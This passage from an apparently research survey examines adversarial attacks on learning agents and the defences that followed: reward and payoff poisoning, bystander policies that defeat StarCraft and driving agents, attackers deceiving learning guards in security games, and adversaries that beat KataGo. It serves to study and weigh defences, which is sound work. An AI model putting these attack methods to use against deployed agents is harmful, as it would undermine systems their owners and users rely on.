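Some researchers who attack learning agents doubt the second premise. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls full control over the environment an impractical assumption, because breaking into an environment or a victim takes too much time and computing power. It says the same of assuming that attackers can monitor and overwrite agents' rewards, as Liu and Lai's mixed attack requires.

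The paper's own attacker adds bystanders, such as extra cars on a simulated road or extra units in the video game StarCraft II. The bystanders can't see the victims' rewards, so they learn from visible signs of failure such as damage and delay. On four StarCraft maps, the victims' win rate fell from at least 95% to at most 10%. In the driving simulations, their success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection.

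This attacker also needs extensive training against its victims, which may be hard to get. On one StarCraft map, two bystanders trained for about 2 million episodes against victims whose policies stayed fixed. Nobody could train that often on a public road, so a real attacker would need an accurate simulator and a good copy of the victims.

Many payoff attacks need far less than full control. Yao and colleagues' attacker corrupts one firm's profit figures, and a compromised LIO robot sends false incentives through a channel its designers gave it. A seller who changes prices, a user who misreports a value to their own bidding agent and a payer who offers a bribe don't have to break into anything. The objection is therefore strong mainly against attacks that rewrite every agent's rewards.

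Realism also matters less for testing a defence than for estimating a risk. A defence that withstands an attacker with full control will also withstand weaker attackers who use the same means. Similarly, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' limits on a fully informed attacker also apply to attackers who know less. But when an attacker with full control succeeds, weaker ones may still fail, so the attack identifies a weakness without showing that anyone is likely to exploit it.

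### What defences followed

An attacker that learns what to target can expose weaknesses that random testing would understate. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removes some of the actions available to a program that has learned a small poker game by playing against itself. The program scored −2.32 when the attacker learned which actions to remove, compared with −1.03 when actions were removed at random in the same number of situations. In a larger version of the game, a stronger learner didn't recover even when it continued to train under the attack.

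Exposing a weakness doesn't provide a defence, however. The next table shows what followed the attacks in the earlier sections.

| Attack | Defence | Test against an attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes that cost nothing if they succeed | Larger deposits, later rewards | By argument only; an attacker with enough money still wins |
| Rewritten payoff tables | Checking for small changes | None |
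| False rewards in a log | Corruption-robust learning | A proof covers any attacker who alters less than a set share |
| False profits for one firm | Slower learning | A proof covers any attacker below a total amount of corruption |
| Auctions that are free at first and then expensive | Robust bidding rules | A proof covers any plan the seller could follow within the permitted formats |
| False incentives among robots | Limits, authentication, audits | None |
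| Workers who differ from the tax planner's assumptions | Training against hostile simulated workers | Partial: simulated opponents who gained from hurting the planner |
| Spoofed orders | Hiding the best price levels | Partial: spoofers who probed for hidden prices lost more than they gained |
| Negotiators trained to extract money | Rules drawn from past losses | Preliminary, with no figures |

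Each of the three defences with proofs limits how much an attacker can change or which auction formats a seller can use. The proofs hold for any method the attacker uses within those limits, so the attacker can't invalidate them by adapting. Rules drawn from past losses are more fragile because they describe what earlier attackers did.

The table can't show whether somebody would have found the same defences without the attacks. Braverman and colleagues' defence is the clearest sign that the attack helped, because it adds the comparisons between values whose absence the seller's scheme exploits. Slower learning is weaker evidence, because it is a general way to reduce the influence of bad data.

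### Guards who learn from an attacker's choices

Gan and colleagues studied a manipulator who responds to the defence. Their example has one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from attacking A if it is unguarded, 1 from attacking B if it is unguarded, and nothing from attacking a guarded target.

The defender does best by guarding A three-quarters of the time. The attacker then expects 0.75 from either target (3 × 0.25 from A and 1 × 0.75 from B), so the defender can lead the attacker to choose A, the better-guarded target, by guarding it very slightly less.

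Now suppose the attacker responds to trial patrols as if A were worth only 1. The defender learns to split the guard's time equally, and the attacker keeps attacking A.

| Attacker's behaviour | Time the guard spends at A and B | Attacker's average gain | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on its true values | 75%, 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Pretends that A is worth 1 | 50%, 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
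| Pretends that A is worth 1, but the defender expects a trick | 50%, 49% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker who can tell any lie can always do best by making the defender learn her maximin strategy, the one that protects her against the worst possible opponent. She could have calculated that strategy from her own payoffs, so she gains nothing by learning.

Their counter-measure is for the defender to commit in advance to a policy, a rule for how she will use what she learns. In the last row of the table, she guards B 49% of the time instead of 50% if A seems to be worth 1. An attacker who keeps up the pretence must then attack B, where it earns less than it would by acting on its true values. If A can be worth only 3 or 1 to an attacker, the attacker earns more by revealing which it is, and the defender's loss returns to 0.25.

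Gan and colleagues illustrate this by slightly cutting the guard's time at B, but making the same cut whatever the defender learns would backfire. An attacker who acted on its true values would face a guard who spent 75% of the time at A and 24% at B, so it would attack B and the defender would lose 0.76. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing a separate response to each type of attacker. It finds the policy with the best worst-case result, relative to what the defender would get from a truthful attacker of the same type. The algorithm is efficient for security games, although the same problem is NP-hard in general games of this kind.

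In tests of the policy on random games with 100 possible attacker types, the defender lost little by ignoring manipulation when the types were purely random. She lost far more when one type's interests were exactly opposed to hers, because the other types could then imitate that one. The best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of what she would have lost to the attackers' lies.

This is good evidence for the third premise, because the simulated attacker chooses its best lie against the policy the researchers are testing. But the model requires the attacker to keep behaving as if the lie were true. An attacker who stopped pretending once the patrols had settled could do better, at the risk of alerting the defender.

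Protection was also possible without knowing about the attack. Earlier methods plan for a range of possible attackers without learning from their behaviour, which makes them immune to this manipulation. Gan and colleagues say that these methods produce weaker strategies, so studying the attack made it possible to protect systems while weakening their strategies less.

### Robust to one disturbance, vulnerable to another

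A defence against one attack may do little against another. Li and colleagues ran the largest test of this among cooperating agents discussed here. Their 82,620 experiments covered 18 tasks, 34 configurations of the learning software, 5 random seeds and 27 test settings. One setting had no disturbance, and the other 26 tested how well a team performed during each of 13 disturbances and how well it recovered afterwards.

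Six of the disturbances affected what agents observed, six affected their actions, and one changed physical properties of the environment such as mass. The observation and action disturbances ranged from random noise to attacks that another learning program optimised. They affected either every agent slightly or one agent more strongly.

Teams that cooperated well in normal conditions also coped well with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Robustness to one kind of disturbance often didn't carry over to another. For example, agents that tolerated noise in everyone's actions could still fail when one agent's observations were wrong.

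None of the 13 disturbances changed the payoffs, so the results don't measure robustness to reward poisoning. But they are a reason not to assume that a defence against false sensor readings would also protect against false rewards.

Li and colleagues also found that a team can become more robust without a defence built for any one attack. Choosing the best software settings for each task improved performance under disturbance by an average of 34.78%, recovery by 60.34% and ordinary cooperation by 52.60%. One of the most useful changes was to speed up learning in the critic, which estimates future rewards, relative to the part that chooses actions. The researchers selected the settings using the same measures they used to report the improvement, so the gain might be smaller under a new kind of disturbance.

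### The record in Go

The board game Go has a longer record of attackers adapting to defences. These attackers win by making moves that a program handles badly, without altering any payoffs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that lures KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Human amateurs can beat this adversary, yet it won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo.

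In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with such rings as starting points for a small share of the program's practice games. *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that the program's evaluations of many of these positions changed dramatically within two months. Later versions defended well against the original adversary.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The second defence repeated a cycle of attack and retraining nine times. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

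| Defence | Games lost to the original adversary | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | None | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent at most | 90% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new adversaries needed only 8% as much computing power as the first defence and 26% as much as the second. The defences did make attacks harder, especially when the program examined more positions per move. One adversary beat the retrained program in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Another still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

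Outside the experiment, KataGo's developer kept adding positions from newly discovered attacks to the training data, including positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move.

A KataGo developer explained the difficulty in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same research. Rings differ in size, in what they enclose and in how close the surrounding groups are to capture, so the number of combinations is enormous. An adversary finds one or two that work and has little reason to look for more. Ordinary practice games rarely contain rings, so the program learns to handle the examples it is shown but not the general principle, which humans grasp easily.

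One new adversary exploited a rule against repeating earlier board positions, without needing a ring. The rule matters so rarely that the network's predictions didn't account for it in the positions the adversary created. Practice against rings could hardly have prepared the program for this attack.

More recent work has reduced the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined both types of network, which lowered the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 recorded games by the original adversary. Those games don't show how the new network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. Go Magic's undated interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still includes circular groups among the things that Go programs struggle with.

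The results from Go support a weak version of the third premise. Studying attacks led to defences that worked against known attacks and made some new ones harder, but no defence in Tseng and colleagues' tests stopped an attacker who was free to adapt. Go should be an easy case, because its rules are fixed and the programs already play far better than humans. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work.

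Other researchers are looking for faster ways to build such a collection. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations that a program handles badly, without first training an adversary.

### Who gains from publication

Attackers sometimes find weaknesses without help from researchers, which supports the fourth premise. The two Norwegian traders worked out Timber Hill's algorithm by trading against it, and the United States outlawed spoofing seven years before Wang and Wellman published their model. In such cases, publication mainly informs defenders who didn't yet know about the problem.

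Publishing an attack can also help directly if somebody can repair the system. KataGo's developer used the published attacks in training and commented on a draft of Tseng and colleagues' paper. An attack on a proposed system, such as the one in Buterin's analysis of SchellingCoin, is even easier to deal with, because the designers can change the plan before anyone depends on it. The weak evidence for the first premise makes the fourth more plausible, because attacks on systems that nobody uses yet can do little immediate harm.

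However, a published attack may be easy to copy. One of the researchers behind the original Go attack learned to perform it without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs. Software further lowers the skill required. Tulane University's project page links to code for some of its attacks and defences. A user of the automated search behind *Profit is the Red Team* wouldn't need to understand why a tactic worked.

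In the table of defences, the balance between attack and defence is least favourable for rewritten payoff tables and false incentives among robots. For each, researchers have published a working attack but only untested ideas for stopping it. An attacker would still need access to the payoffs or to a robot, which limits the harm.

The benefits of studying attacks are hard to limit to defenders. In the nine rounds of attack and retraining, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing power to find attacks as to learn to resist them. They therefore recommend developing ways to find many different attacks with less computing power. The same methods would also make it easier to find a single attack, which is all an attacker needs. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance in Go favours attackers, even though defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power.

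The adversaries trained by repeatedly querying a copy of the victim's network, which is easy with open-source software. A company can make this harder by keeping its pricing or bidding software private and limiting how often outsiders can test it. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against a transformer program it had never trained on. Even so, there is a stronger argument for publishing the general weakness than for publishing a ready-made attack on a particular system whose owner hasn't had time to respond.

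### Staying responsive to lawful incentives

The fifth premise matters little in Go. Tseng and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game, playing well against ordinary opponents does not fundamentally conflict with playing well against hostile ones. An agent in an economy has a harder task, because it must resist false payoffs and still adjust when a real price or tax changes.

Careless defences can make a system perform worse when it isn't under attack. In the bystander attack paper, retraining the victims on one StarCraft map raised their win rate under attack from 0 to 80% but lowered it from 95% to 35% without an attack. The retraining hadn't settled, so part of this loss may reflect a poor method. PATROL, a more sophisticated defence, kept the win rate at 98% without an attack and 82% under attack on a simple map with one victim and one attacker. The win rate under attack fell to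 38% after the number of attackers was changed and the attackers were retrained.

An agent that receives its payoff only as a number can't tell a false fine from a lawful one, so resisting false payoffs can conflict with responding to real ones. Suppose a pricing agent ignores any profit that differs by more than 10% from the average of those it has accepted. It would ignore the effect of a new 20% tax on profits, yet an attacker could still lower the reported profits by 5% at a time and wait for the average to follow. Slowing the agent's learning as a defense would also delay its response to a real tax.

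Robust bidding rules avoid this conflict. They change which comparisons the bidder makes without making it ignore prices, so it still learns to buy at a good price and stop at a bad one. The defender's policy in the security games can also preserve most of the value of learning. The small loss of welfare from robust tax planning might be acceptable if the danger were real.

Another approach is to check where a payoff came from before the agent learns from it. A government can publish its tax rates and a firm can compare reported profits with its sales records, so even a large change would pass if it were genuine. This works against an intruder who falsifies numbers, but the seller's prices and the briber's payments are genuine and would also pass.

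In those cases, somebody has to decide which genuine incentives an agent may act on. The owner of a bidding program has a clear interest in making it robust to the seller's scheme, but the owner of a program that takes bribes for its votes may not, because the program earns more by accepting them and others bear the loss.
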